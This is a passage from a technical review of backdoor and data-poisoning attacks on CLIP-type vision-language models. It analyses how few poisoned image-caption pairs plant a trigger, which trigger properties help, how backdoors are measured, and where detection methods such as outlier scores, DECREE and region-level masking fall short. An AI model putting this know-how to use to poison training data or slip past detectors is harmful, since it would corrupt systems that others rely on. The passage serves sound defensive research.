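Some evidence suggests that trained models behave roughly this way. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which small pictures of other objects, at most 10% of the original size, were pasted onto ImageNet photographs. CLIP's accuracy correlated with the pointwise mutual information between the pasted object and the photograph's class in the pretraining captions, dropping when the two rarely occurred together. The experiment used ordinary objects, so it doesn't show that a rare trigger follows the same rule.

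*Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025) argues theoretically that the loss strengthens shortcuts between objects and scenes that often occur together. The argument starts from the known result that lowering the loss raises a lower bound on mutual information. But mutual information is an average over all pairs, so the bound can't establish how strong any single link becomes.

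### Why a rare trigger gets learned at all

These results show that learning the trigger lowers the loss, but not that a deep network will learn it in an ordinary training run. Four explanations seem plausible, but none has been proved for CLIP.

The weight β_i is close to 1 for a pair that the model matches badly and close to 0 for one that it matches well. If a picture of a dog contains a patch and is captioned "banana", the pair starts out badly matched and stays so until the model learns to associate the patch with "banana" or memorises the picture. These weights follow directly from the loss, but the formula doesn't determine whether they make up for the patch's rarity. That depends on how well the model has learned everything else.

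Ren and Li (2023), in *On the Importance of Contrastive Loss in Multimodal Learning*, prove a related result for linear encoders with normalised outputs. Training only on matching pairs can leave the encoders with little more than the strongest direction. Adding mismatched pairs evens out the directions, so the encoders learn the weaker ones too. However, the proof only covers a spread of signal strengths of at most a small constant times the logarithm of the number of input dimensions. For 1,000 dimensions that logarithm is about 7, far below the 174-to-1 ratio of the dog's covariance to the trigger's.

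*The trigger appears many times during training.* Carlini and Terzis trained for 30 epochs, or passes through the data, with batches of 1,024. Over those epochs, 300 planted pairs in three million appear 9,000 times in total, about once every ten batches. With 300 planted pairs, the effect was nearly the same whether the training set had 50,000 pairs or three million. This is probably the clearest evidence against covariance as the deciding factor, because the trigger's covariance differs about sixtyfold between those sets while its number of appearances is the same. The number of appearances doesn't fully explain the effect either, since with 75 planted pairs the effect weakened in the sets of two and three million.

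*SuperCLIP* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that exposure is enough. It argues that rare concepts seldom form useful contrasts within a batch, so contrastive training can hardly learn them without enormous batches. This seems right for distinctions between two rare concepts, which may never appear in the same batch. But learning a trigger doesn't require two rare concepts to appear together. To match a patched image to its caption, the model only has to distinguish a banana caption from about a thousand ordinary ones, and almost any batch provides those.

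*The encoder has spare capacity.* Carlini and Terzis never succeeded in planting a backdoor in a model with one million parameters. Results varied from run to run with five million parameters and were consistently strong with 30 million. This fits the idea that larger encoders have spare capacity to learn the backdoor, but larger models are also more accurate in general, and the experiment can't show which of these explains the result.

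The trigger may not need a direction of its own. In the worked example, suppose the 300 other banana captions all accompany real bananas, and no other pictures show any. The patch and the fruit then have equal covariance with the word, so in the linear account they share a single direction, and a model that learns that direction learns both. The combined feature "patch or fruit" has a correlation of 1 with the word, higher than the dog's 0.73.

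The association forms more readily when the patch is easy to detect. In Carlini and Terzis's tests on pictures 224 pixels wide, a patch two pixels wide had no effect, but one four pixels wide had an effect. Both patches predict the caption equally well, so the difference must come from how easily the encoder detects them. With 75 planted pairs, a patch that was always in the same corner produced a clear association, while one at random positions produced almost none. With more planted pairs, the disadvantage of random positions disappeared. Ease of detection and number of appearances can apparently substitute for each other to some extent.

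### Does a shared cue displace other content?

In a poisoned training set, very few pairs contain a trigger. In *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024) tested the opposite extreme by adding an artificial cue to every pair. They gave each image and its captions a unique number, which they overlaid on the image as handwritten digits and added to the end of each caption. The numbers had nothing to do with the scene and left the original picture and words in place, so adding them should not have harmed a model that learned everything useful in the pairs.

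They fine-tuned CLIP and trained a smaller model, VSE++, from scratch on Flickr30k and MS-COCO, two sets of photographs with five captions per photograph. The models then had to find the right captions for each image and the right image for each caption. The score is the sum of six success rates, each a percentage, so the maximum is 600. Both models scored perfectly when the test pairs also had numbers, but their scores fell sharply without them. The last column of the table shows the results with a second loss added, which makes the model reconstruct the meaning of each caption from its embedding.

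| Model and data | Trained without numbers | Trained with numbers, tested without | The same, with reconstruction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Flickr30k | 543.5 | 436.2 | 463.6 |
| CLIP, MS-COCO | 447.5 | 149.4 | 223.4 |
| VSE++, Flickr30k | 409.0 | 3.4 | 274.6 |
| VSE++, MS-COCO | 363.8 | 0.7 | 71.3 |

The control runs show that the digits did not lower scores merely by being present. When only the images or only the captions had numbers, CLIP's scores did not drop, and those of VSE++ dropped slightly at most. Giving every pair the same number did not hurt CLIP either, as expected from the gradient, where content shared by all captions cancels. The loss of other content grew as Bleeker and colleagues allowed more distinct numbers.

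The gradient also explains the collapse of VSE++. Once the digits identify the right caption with near certainty, the gradient on the image embedding almost vanishes, so the model learns little more about the scene. The reconstruction loss restored much of the lost score on Flickr30k. The same network could therefore represent more than the digits when the training objective rewarded it, so a lack of capacity can't be the main cause of the collapse.

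It is less clear why CLIP scored lower than it did before fine-tuning. A vanishing pull explains why a model doesn't learn new features, but not why it loses those it already had. One possible reason is that all embeddings have length one, so reducing the scene's share of that length leaves more for the digits, which separate the pairs better. CLIP's results with a different remedy, which disturbs whichever features the model currently relies on, fit this explanation fairly well. In a separate set of runs, that remedy raised CLIP's Flickr30k score from 436.7 to 495.2, but it didn't help VSE++.

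Bleeker and colleagues also prove a theorem about images with several captions, where one caption might mention a red car and another the street. According to the theorem, contrastive training never yields an image embedding with all the information in the captions. The proof assumes that training keeps only what the image shares with the current caption. They acknowledge that no term in the loss requires this, so the experiments are better evidence of displacement than the theorem is.

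A rare trigger should displace much less. The patch can outweigh the dog in a patched picture, but the model still has to match ordinary dog pictures by their contents, so it keeps learning about dogs. This would explain why poisoned models keep their accuracy on clean images. The experiments with numbers don't test this directly, because they varied how many distinct numbers there were, not how many pairs had one.

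## How an association is measured and found

Researchers can measure an association by adding the cue to test images and comparing the model's output with and without it. If they don't know the cue, they must first look for it in the training data or the trained model.

### What attack success rate misses

Attack success rate does not count a rise in similarity that is too small to put the target concept first, as with the weak cue described earlier. But if a photograph of a plantain is already almost as similar to "banana" as to "plantain", a rise of 0.01 in its similarity to "banana" is enough to change its label. The same association can therefore get a low or a high rate, depending on the test pictures and the list of classes.

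The rate also depends on what the user does with the model. Xiang, Yang and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Native Success*, reproduced five published backdoors in CLIP and tested each model on several tasks, mainly with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For three of the five, including the one by Carlini and Terzis, almost every triggered picture went to the target class when pictures were classified from their image embeddings. The same models scored 0.0001 in image-text retrieval. Xiang and colleagues attribute the difference to the backdoor's location in the image encoder, which has little influence on tasks driven by text queries.

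In experiments by Carlini and Terzis, a backdoor could fail with a linear probe, but Bansal and colleagues still measured an attack success rate of 89.81% after fitting a linear classifier to an encoder that had learned from 1,500 patched pictures. A backdoor that fails in one use may still work in another, so a low success rate in one use doesn't show that a model has no backdoor.

### The backdoor z-score

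Estimating attack success rates also takes a lot of compute. In Carlini and Terzis's experiments, each model contained only one backdoor and results varied between training runs, so they trained 32 models for each setting. One comparison took nearly 10,000 GPU-hours. For later experiments they switched to a steadier measure, the *backdoor z-score*, which needed only eight models per setting.

The z-score measures how alike pictures become when they all contain the trigger. If u and v are random pictures, a is the trigger and s is cosine similarity, then

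$$z=\frac{\operatorname{mean}\,s(u\text{ with }a,\;v\text{ with }a)-\operatorname{mean}\,s(u,v)}{\operatorname{sd}\,s(u,v)}$$

where sd is the standard deviation. In one poisoned model, two triggered pictures had an average similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.1 for two ordinary pictures. Carlini and Terzis describe this as a difference of five standard deviations, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.14.

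Their printed formula divides by the variance instead of the standard deviation. With these figures the variance is about 0.018, which would give a z-score of about 37. Their reported z-scores for 30-million-parameter models lie between 5.1 and 5.9, so they almost certainly divided by the standard deviation.

A pairwise similarity of 0.78 means the triggered pictures share one dominant direction. The average similarity among many unit-length vectors equals the squared length of their mean, so the mean has a length of about 0.88. This is also the average cosine between a triggered picture and the shared direction. For ordinary pictures, the corresponding figure is about 0.32.

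Carlini and Terzis use the z-score as a substitute for attack success rate because the model is much more likely to give two pictures the same class when their embeddings are similar. However, the formula does not include text embeddings, so a high score shows that the trigger makes picture embeddings similar to each other, but not that they are close to the embedding of "banana".

Adding the same patch to a set of pictures makes them somewhat more similar even to an encoder without a backdoor, because they now have the patch in common. In *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) compared a clean encoder with a backdoored one, both trained on CIFAR-10. Adding the trigger raised the average similarity among 1,024 pictures from 0.22 to 0.29 in the clean encoder and from 0.24 to 0.99 in the backdoored one. A small positive z-score is therefore weak evidence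 of a backdoor unless a clean model gets a clearly lower score with the same patch.

### The distance between a picture and its triggered copy

Bansal and colleagues measure the squared distance between the embeddings of each picture and its triggered copy, calculated as 2 − 2 × cosine similarity. The table compares the earlier figures for the clean and poisoned models with those for two kinds of fine-tuning. Each figure is an average over 500 ImageNet pictures with the blended trigger. CleanCLIP, Bansal and colleagues' fine-tuning method, adds a self-supervised loss.

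| Model | Squared distance | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean data | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Poisoned | 1.62 | 0.19 |
| Poisoned, then CleanCLIP | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Poisoned, then supervised fine-tuning | 0.71 | 0.65 |

Blending a pattern into a picture alters the picture, so the embedding moves somewhat even in a clean model, which was not trained on the trigger. The clean model's shift of 0.40 is therefore the baseline, and only the distance beyond it counts as evidence of an association.

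Even this excess does not rank the models reliably. The distance is greater after supervised fine-tuning than after CleanCLIP, but the attack success rate for this trigger is 0% after supervised fine-tuning and 9.8% after CleanCLIP. The comparison is rough because the two rates come from different kinds of classifier. Still, a trigger can move an image's embedding a fair distance without moving it towards the target concept.

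Comparing triggered pictures with photographs of real bananas is a misleading way to check the direction. Zero-shot classification only requires a triggered picture to be more similar to the text "banana" than to the other class texts, which is possible even if the picture is far from every photograph of a banana. In the poisoned model, Bansal and colleagues found a squared distance of 1.5 between triggered pictures and banana photographs, a cosine similarity of 0.25. After CleanCLIP the distance was 0.5, so by this measure the backdoor would seem to have grown stronger.

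A, the average rise in similarity to the text "banana", avoids this problem if it is compared with the rise for other class names. It needs the same pictures as the distance, plus one text per class. Measuring it on a clean model as well would show how much of the rise comes from the trigger's appearance.

### Looking for outliers in the training data

All these measures require knowing the trigger. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) look for poisoned pairs without knowing the trigger, the target concept or how many pairs are poisoned. They train a CLIP model on the suspect data in the normal way, so that it learns any backdoor the data contains. They then check whether each training image lies in an unusually empty part of the joint embedding space.

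For an image q, the procedure draws a random batch of 2,048 pairs and measures the distance from q to all their image and caption embeddings. The distance to the k-th nearest of these is the *k-distance*, and k is normally 16. A large k-distance means that q has few close neighbours. But some regions of the space are emptier than others, so the *simplified local outlier factor* (SLOF) compares the k-distance of q with those of its k nearest neighbours, the set N(q):

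$$\mathrm{SLOF}(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in N(q)}\frac{k\text{-dist}(q)}{k\text{-dist}(o)}$$

If q has a k-distance of 0.9 and its neighbours each have a k-distance of 0.6, its SLOF is 1.5. An image scores about 1 if the area around it is as crowded as the areas around its neighbours.

A ratio of distances understates the difference in density. In a plane, a circle of twice the radius has four times the area, and in d dimensions the factor is 2 to the power d. *Dimensionality-aware outlier detection* (DAO) allows for this by raising each ratio to a power:

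$$\mathrm{DAO}(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in N(q)}\left(\frac{k\text{-dist}(q)}{k\text{-dist}(o)}\right)^{\mathrm{LID}(o)}$$

LID(o), the local intrinsic dimensionality, measures how fast the number of points grows with distance from o. If F(r) is the share of points within distance r of o, LID(o) is the limit of r·F′(r)/F(r) as r shrinks to zero. When F(r) is proportional to r^d, LID(o) equals d. The ratio of 1.5 becomes a score of about 58 when the local dimension is 10. SLOF is the special case in which every local dimension is 1.

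Huang and colleagues tested the scores on the 2.3 million pairs from CC3M that they could still download. They used two image encoders, a convolutional network (ResNet-50) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16). The last three columns of the table give the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability, in percent, that a random poisoned image gets a higher score than a random clean one. Guessing would give an AUC of 50.

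| Trigger and share of pairs | Encoder | Attack success rate (%) | k-distance | SLOF | DAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, 0.01% | ResNet-50 | 100.0 | 99.75 | 99.86 | 99.86 |
| Label-consistent patch, 0.07% | ResNet-50 | 95.0 | 96.75 | 97.10 | 97.06 |
| Patch, 0.1% | ViT-B/16 | 99.8 | 98.48 | 96.42 | 95.27 |
| Label-consistent patch, 0.07% | ViT-B/16 | 19.0 | 69.22 | 71.48 | 70.82 |
| Slight warping, 0.1% | ViT-B/16 | 12.2 | 98.45 | 96.59 | 95.59 |

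The theoretical advantage of DAO made hardly any difference here, and the plain k-distance was often as good or better. Label-consistent triggers were the hardest to find, especially with the transformer. The weak backdoor in that model does not seem to explain this. A trigger that hardly moves a picture gives a detector little to find, but the warping trigger had an even lower attack success rate and the detectors still found it. Perhaps the transformer memorised the false captions of the warped training pictures without learning a rule that worked on new ones, which it could not do with label-consistent pairs because they have no false captions.

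A detector with an AUC close to 100 can still raise many false alarms, because poisoned pairs are so rare. For the patch with ResNet-50, a SLOF threshold that catches 95% of the poisoned images also flags 0.25% of the clean ones. In 2.3 million pairs, it flags about 220 poisoned images and roughly 5,700 clean ones. For the label-consistent patch, a threshold with the same detection rate flags 11.23% of the clean images, or about 258,000.

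Some of these flagged images are worth removing anyway. Near the top of the list for the original CC3M, Huang and colleagues found placeholders reading "this image is no longer available" and a repeated birthday-cake picture that acts like a trigger, although nobody planted it. The search takes about 15 minutes on four GPUs, excluding model training.

### Clustered and sparse at once

Triggered pictures form a cluster, according to both the z-score and the plots by Bansal and colleagues. Huang and colleagues agree, but also report that these pictures have unusually sparse neighbourhoods. This is mostly because their procedure looks for a picture's neighbours only within a random batch. If 0.01% of the pairs are poisoned, a batch of 2,048 contains on average 0.2 triggered pictures, so the 16 nearest neighbours of a triggered picture are almost all ordinary pictures and captions, which lie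 far away. If the procedure compared it with all 2.3 million pairs, these would include the other 229 or so triggered pictures, and its 16 nearest neighbours might well all be triggered.

Tests with more poisoned pairs partly support this explanation. They all use the patch trigger, and the last two columns again give the AUC.

| Share of pairs poisoned | Expected triggered pictures per batch | k | k-distance | SLOF |
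|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2 | 16 | 99.75 | 99.86 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 16 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| 1% | 20 | 16 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| 5% | 102 | 16 | 100.00 | 99.87 |
| 10% | 205 | 16 | 95.39 | 63.00 |
| 10% | 205 | 256 | 100.00 | 99.99 |

At a 10% poisoning rate, all 16 nearest neighbours of a triggered picture can be other triggered pictures, and SLOF does little better than guessing. With k = 256, the neighbourhood is larger than the cluster of triggered pictures, so it includes ordinary pictures again and detection recovers.

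Detection is still almost perfect at 5%, which is harder to explain because a batch with about 102 triggered pictures should easily supply 16 triggered neighbours. The cluster may be tight only compared with random pairs of ordinary pictures, which is the comparison the z-score makes. Many of the 16 nearest neighbours of an ordinary beach photograph probably show beaches too, so they may be closer to it than triggered pictures are to one another until the cluster becomes very crowded.

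Someone who doesn't know how many pairs in a dataset are poisoned can't choose k to suit that number. But in tests by Huang and colleagues, the results for SLOF, DAO and the k-distance changed little between k = 16 and k = 256, so using the larger value seems to do little harm. Using the local dimension alone as the score would be much riskier, because its AUC was 99.29 at a poisoning rate of 0.01% but 0.29 at 1%, where poisoned images got almost all the lowest scores.

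### Detection by loss or similarity

Anti-backdoor learning, a method developed for ordinary classifiers, looks for training examples whose loss is unusually low early in training, on the assumption that a trigger is easier to learn than a normal object. Bansal and colleagues adapted the method to CLIP. In their main version, they ran every pair of the poisoned dataset through OpenAI's original CLIP, which had never seen the trigger, and flagged the 10,000 pairs whose image and caption were least similar, instead of using the training loss.

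Of 1,500 planted pairs, the test found 64.66% with the visible patch and 54.26% with the blended trigger. With label-consistent triggers it found 3 pairs, which is no better than chance, since picking 10,000 pairs at random from three million would have found about 5. The test failed there because a picture of a banana with a small patch still fits a caption about a banana. The outlier scores did much better on such pairs with ResNet-50 because they came from a model that had learned the trigger, so the patch itself affected the embeddings.

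Bansal and colleagues also tried to detect poisoned pairs during training. They flagged the pairs with the highest similarity between image and caption after a given number of epochs, because this similarity rose much faster for poisoned pairs than for ordinary ones. Among 1.5 million pairs, the top 5,000 at epoch 8 contained 368 of 1,000 pairs with the blended trigger and 168 of 1,000 with the warping trigger. No single epoch worked well for all three numbers of poisoned pairs (75, 300 and 1,000).

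Huang and colleagues stayed closer to the original method and averaged each pair's loss over the first ten epochs. For the patch with ResNet-50, the AUC was 27.86, much worse than the 50 expected from guessing. They note that the loss is noisy because it depends on which other pairs are in the batch. Noise alone would only bring the AUC towards 50, so the poisoned pairs must usually have had a higher loss than the clean ones. This could happen if much of the average came from before the model learned the trigger, when the poisoned pairs were just badly matched.

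### Searching a finished model

Users who download a model often can't inspect its training data. The methods they can use differ in how much access they need.

| Method | Access to the model | What else it needs | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger reconstruction | Weights | Ordinary pictures and a suspected caption | A pattern that moves pictures towards the caption |
| Encoder scanning | Weights | Ordinary pictures | A pattern that makes embeddings alike, and a verdict on the encoder |
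| Region-level test | Outputs only | The suspect picture | The region with the most influence |
| Attribution to components | Weights and internal activity | Pictures with a known or suspected trigger | The encoder, attention heads or neurons involved |

*Trigger reconstruction* starts from a suspected caption and searches for a small pattern that moves any picture towards it. Huang and colleagues represent the pattern by an image Δ and a mask m, which sets how strongly each pixel of the pattern replaces the pixel of the original picture x:

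$$x'=m\odot\Delta+(1-m)\odot x$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Starting from an initial guess, the search adjusts m and Δ step by step to make x′ more similar to the caption, with penalties for a large mask and for rough patterns. (The printed objective minimises the similarity, presumably because of a missing minus sign.)

A pattern found this way may be an adversarial perturbation, which someone can compute for almost any model, rather than something the model learned from a repeated cue. Huang and colleagues tried to rule this out by comparing their birthday-cake pattern, which had an attack success rate of 92.38%, with patterns from two searches for "a photo of great white shark", which reached only 45.37% and 13.09%. But the cake search started from a picture of the cake, with the mask fully on, while the shark searches started from random values. A fairer control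 would have started from a picture of a shark, since a pasted object can change a classification without any backdoor, as the tennis ball did in the experiments by Khaddaj and colleagues.

Having to suspect a caption first is a serious limitation for contrastive models. Scanners for ordinary classifiers can check each class in a fixed list to find one that an unusually small pattern can make the classifier predict. A contrastive model accepts any text, so a scanner can't check every possible caption.

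Scanning a classifier built on the encoder can miss a backdoor if the classifier's classes don't include the backdoor's target. Feng and colleagues showed this with an encoder whose target was a picture of the digit one. They tried Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a trigger for each class, and ABS, which artificially activates neurons. Both scanners flagged a classifier for house numbers, which had "one" as a class, but missed the backdoor in classifiers for everyday objects and traffic signs, which didn't.

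Another approach trains a second model to tell clean encoders from backdoored ones. Feng and colleagues note that one such method needs 2,048 encoders of each kind. Training one backdoored encoder takes 48 hours, so training all 2,048 one after another would take over 11 years.

Feng and colleagues' own method, DECREE, needs neither a class list nor a suspected caption. It searches for the smallest pattern that gives all pictures nearly the same embedding, whatever that embedding is. A small patch is enough in a backdoored encoder, because the encoder has already been trained to give pictures with the trigger similar embeddings. A clean encoder needs a much larger pattern, so DECREE treats an encoder as suspect if the pattern it finds is small. Feng and colleagues tested it on 444 encoders with three types of backdoor, including image encoders from CLIP-type models, and report consistently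 high accuracy, even with little or no access to the pretraining data.

The method assumes that the trigger looks the same in every picture and works on pictures of every class except the target. It could miss a cue that works only on some pictures, such as a watermark that affects only outdoor scenes. It could also miss a weak association, because the cue never pulls the embeddings close enough together. Both limits could matter a great deal for accidental cues, because a whole background can't fit into a small patch and nothing in the data guarantees that it has the same effect on every picture.

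### Testing one picture region by region

The 2026 method CLIPGuard works on a single suspect picture and needs only the embeddings and similarity scores that the model returns. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP*, divide the picture into a grid, mask one cell at a time and measure how far the embedding moves. A separate segmentation model then outlines the objects or patches in the most sensitive cells. The method paints over each candidate region with plausible background and gives it the score

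$$\text{score}=\alpha\,\Delta e+\beta\,\Delta\mathrm{Sim}$$

Here Δe is the distance the embedding moves when the region disappears, and ΔSim is the average drop in similarity to the texts that matched the original picture best. The weights α and β balance the two. If the score exceeds a threshold, the method treats the region as a trigger and keeps the repainted version.

Both triggers and important objects can get high scores. Painting over the only dog in a photograph also moves the embedding and lowers the similarity to "dog". The same kind of masking can show how much CLIP relies on ordinary backgrounds, which are not triggers. Mistaking such ordinary content for a trigger lowers accuracy on clean pictures. On STL-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy fell from 91.13% to 86.34% in the model with a visible patch.

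Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report the attack success rate after repair, not how often the method finds the right region. In the same model, the rate fell from 98.18% to 2.90%. It also fell from 97.34% to 6.19% for a blended trigger, which covers the whole picture rather than one region. Repainting parts of a picture may therefore disrupt a trigger that the method hasn't located, so the lower rates are only indirect evidence that the method locates triggers.

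These results come from CLIP encoders fine-tuned on small datasets in which 10% of the pictures had the trigger. Removing a patch may have less effect on a model that learned from one poisoned pair in 10,000. With an 8 × 8 grid, the method takes about 0.16 seconds for a picture from STL-10 and almost a second for a larger photograph, which is practical for checking suspicious pictures but slow for searching millions.

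### Tracing the effect inside the model

Swapping encoders between a clean and a poisoned contrastive model shows which encoder carries the backdoor. Xiang and colleagues did this with a model poisoned by the method of Carlini and Terzis. The poisoned image encoder, paired with the clean text encoder, assigned 99.99% of pictures containing the trigger to the target class. This fell to 9.94% with the clean image encoder and the poisoned text encoder, close to the 9.91% for two clean encoders. The 9.94% probably doesn't indicate a weak backdoor, because CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, and about a tenth of the pictures would go to the target class anyway if the test included pictures of that class.

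This result agrees with the earlier argument that training on varied captions tends to change the image encoder. The swap doesn't show where in that encoder the association is, and it requires a clean model with compatible embeddings. Xiang and colleagues had such a model because all their poisoned models started from OpenAI's published weights. If a model were trained from scratch, another model's encoders would use different directions for the same concepts, so the swap would fail even without a backdoor.

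Associations can be traced more finely to attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine how information moves between image regions or words. *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) describes the heads of CLIP-based classifiers by the concepts they respond to, and finds that a trigger changes those concepts substantially in a backdoored model but hardly at all in a clean one. This comparison helps explain a known trigger but doesn't find an unknown one, because it requires images that contain the trigger.

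*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) shows the same limitation in BERT, a text-only language model. In backdoored versions, a small share of the attention heads concentrate heavily on the trigger words, but the attention pattern looks normal on ordinary sentences. If image encoders behave the same way, inspecting their heads with ordinary pictures would not reveal the backdoor. An investigator could use a reconstructed pattern as the test input instead, but the attribution would then describe the model's response to that pattern, which may differ from its response to the original trigger.

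## How few planted pairs are enough

Carlini and Terzis (released 2021, published 2022) were the first to measure systematically how few poisoned pairs are enough to attack a CLIP-type model. For each number of poisoned pairs, they trained 32 models with a ResNet-50 image encoder on CC3M. The backdoor mentioned earlier, which worked about half the time in zero-shot classification, took 300 poisoned pairs, or one in ten thousand.

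Making a model misclassify one chosen photograph took far fewer planted pairs than a backdoor, because the model can memorise that photograph, while a backdoor has to work on new pictures. After training with three pairs that matched the photograph with wrong captions, the models gave it the intended wrong class 40% of the time, out of 1,000 possible classes.

### The higher figures from CleanCLIP

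Bansal and colleagues used the same dataset and the same type of image encoder, with "banana" as the target concept, and got much higher success rates. They trained one model for each number of poisoned pairs.

| Poisoned pairs in three million | Share | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.0025% | 95.26% |
| 300 | 0.01% | 98.1% |
| 1,500 | 0.05% | 99.94% |

With 1,500 pairs, the invisible triggers worked about as well as the patch: 99.45% for the blended pattern and 99.17% for slight warping. Label-consistent triggers did less well, at 83.58%, and the gradient formula may explain why. The pictures in these pairs do show bananas, so once the model recognises the fruit, it can match most of them to their captions without the patch, and the gradient on the patch shrinks. When the caption is false, the patch is the only thing in the picture that predicts the word.

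Carlini and Terzis contrast their 0.01% with earlier backdoors in other kinds of model, which needed about 1% of the training data on average. But those earlier experiments kept the labels correct, so the label-consistent result is a fairer comparison. The 1,500 pairs in that experiment made up 0.05% of the training set, about a twentieth of the earlier figure, though the datasets and models also differ.

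### Why the two studies disagree

With 300 poisoned pairs in CC3M, one group measured an attack success rate of about 50% and the other 98.1%, both on zero-shot classification of ImageNet pictures. Huang and colleagues, whose detection tests used a slightly smaller copy of CC3M, measured 100% with a ResNet-50 and the same share of poisoned pairs, so the 50% figure is the unusual one. The first two groups' training procedures differed in many ways.

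| | Carlini and Terzis | Bansal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 1,024 | 128 |
| Epochs | 30 | 64 |
| Updates to the model | about 88,000 | about 1.5 million |
| Optimiser | SGD with momentum | AdamW |
| Target class | random ImageNet class | always "banana" |
| Captions of poisoned pairs | existing captions that contain the class name | short captions like the test prompts |
| Trigger position | fixed | random |
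| Models per setting | 32 | 1 |

Repeating each poisoned pair over more epochs can't fully explain the higher success rate in the CleanCLIP experiments. Those experiments used 75 pairs over 64 epochs, for a total of 4,800 appearances, and had a success rate of 95%. Carlini and Terzis used 300 pairs over 30 epochs, for a total of 9,000 appearances, and had a success rate of about 50%.

The number of updates is a more plausible candidate. Bansal and colleagues used smaller batches and more epochs, so they made about 17 times as many updates, which gave their models more opportunity to fit rare patterns. But a larger batch compares each image with more wrong captions, which should strengthen the training incentive to use the patch, so the net effect of batch size is hard to predict.

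The optimisers also treat rare patterns differently. SGD changes each parameter in proportion to its gradient. AdamW first divides the gradient by a running estimate of its usual size, so a parameter that seldom gets a large gradient moves further than it otherwise would. If some parameters respond mainly to the trigger, AdamW could help the model learn it.

The captions may matter as much as the training procedure. In one of Carlini and Terzis's models, triggered pictures were highly similar to each other, which shows that the image encoder had learned the patch. It doesn't show that the pictures were close to the text embedding of the target class. They took their captions from the training set, where a caption with the word "basketball" might describe a hoop on a rural house. The average of such captions may be less similar to the class prompt than Bansal and colleagues' captions were.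 A random target class may also have many close competitors, as ImageNet's dog breeds do, whereas "banana" has few.

Neither group varied the batch size, epochs, optimiser or caption wording separately in its backdoor experiments, so all these explanations remain untested. Measuring how similar triggered pictures are to both the planted captions and the class prompts would at least test the caption explanation.

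In *Effective Backdoor Mitigation in Vision-Language Models Depends on the Pre-training Objective* (2023), Verma, Bhatt and colleagues report success rates above 99% with 0.05% of the pairs poisoned. They used batches of 256 but otherwise copied much of the CleanCLIP setup, including 64 epochs, AdamW and "banana" as the target label. Their result confirms that the high success rates are reproducible, but it doesn't explain the lower one. They also say that Carlini and Terzis reached a success rate of at least 80% with 75 pairs, but the original paper reports 50% with 300.

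### Does the number or the share matter?

For large datasets, it matters a great deal whether planting an association takes a fixed share of the pairs or a fixed number of them. In a set of 400 million pairs, 0.01% is 40,000 pairs, while 300 pairs are only 0.000075%.

In earlier work, Carlini and Terzis trained on subsets of CC3M with a fixed number of poisoned pairs and measured the effect with the backdoor z-score. The table adds the share of poisoned pairs to their results.

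| Poisoned pairs | Training pairs | Share | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 50,000 | 0.6% | strong |
| 300 | 3 million | 0.01% | strong |
| 75 | 1 million | 0.0075% | strong |
| 75 | 2 million | 0.00375% | weaker |
| 75 | 3 million | 0.0025% | weaker |

Researchers have concluded that once a dataset contains enough poisoned pairs, it can grow without weakening the backdoor. Their results show that the backdoor's strength is neither proportional to the poisoned pairs' share of the dataset nor determined by their number alone.

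However, a threshold in the share of planted pairs would explain the results just as well. The strong results all came from shares of at least 0.0075%, and the weaker ones from shares of 0.00375% or less. Carlini and Terzis never tested 300 planted pairs at a share below 0.01%. Training with 300 planted pairs in a set of 12 million would help decide the question, since the share would be 0.0025%, the same share at which 75 pairs had a weaker effect.

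Any such threshold also depends on how the model is trained. Bansal and colleagues still had a success rate of 95% when poisoned pairs made up only 0.0025% of the dataset. They also put 1,500 poisoned pairs in datasets of 500,000, 1.5 million and three million pairs, and had success rates of 99.73%, 98.85% and 99.94%. Verma and colleagues kept the poisoned share at 0.05% while doubling the dataset to six million pairs, and the success rate was again above 99%. These rates are all too close to 100% to show whether the number or the share of poisoned pairs matters more.

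In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders*, Yang, He and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned CLIP on data that included captions about boats paired with pictures of dogs, then searched with new captions about boats. With 0.24% of the pairs poisoned, a dog appeared among the first ten results for about half of the captions, which left room for the effect to grow or shrink. When they cut the dataset to a half and a quarter of its size and kept the same share poisoned, the number of poisoned pairs fell too, but the strength of the effect showed no relation to dataset size. This suggests that the share of poisoned pairs matters more than their number, although these pairs contained no trigger and the model was already trained.

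### Evidence from larger datasets

Tests on single chosen photographs allow comparison across a much wider range of dataset sizes. Carlini and Terzis repeated that test on 15 million pairs from YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues later trained one model on LAION-400M, a web dataset of about 400 million pairs, in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023). They replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy and left the captions unchanged.

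| Dataset | Pairs in the dataset | Poisoned pairs | Share | Chosen picture misread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | 3 million | 3 | 0.0001% | 40% |
| YFCC | 15 million | 15 | 0.0001% | 20% |
| LAION-400M | about 400 million | 1,000 | 0.00025% | 60% |

The number of poisoned pairs rises from three in the top row to 1,000 in the bottom row, but success rises only from 40% to 60%. The poisoned share of the dataset is a better guide here than the number, though still a rough one, because success halved from CC3M to YFCC at the same share. The comparison is also limited because the datasets have different kinds of captions, the image encoders differ, and the bottom row comes from a single model whose poisoned pairs had to use captions already in the dataset.

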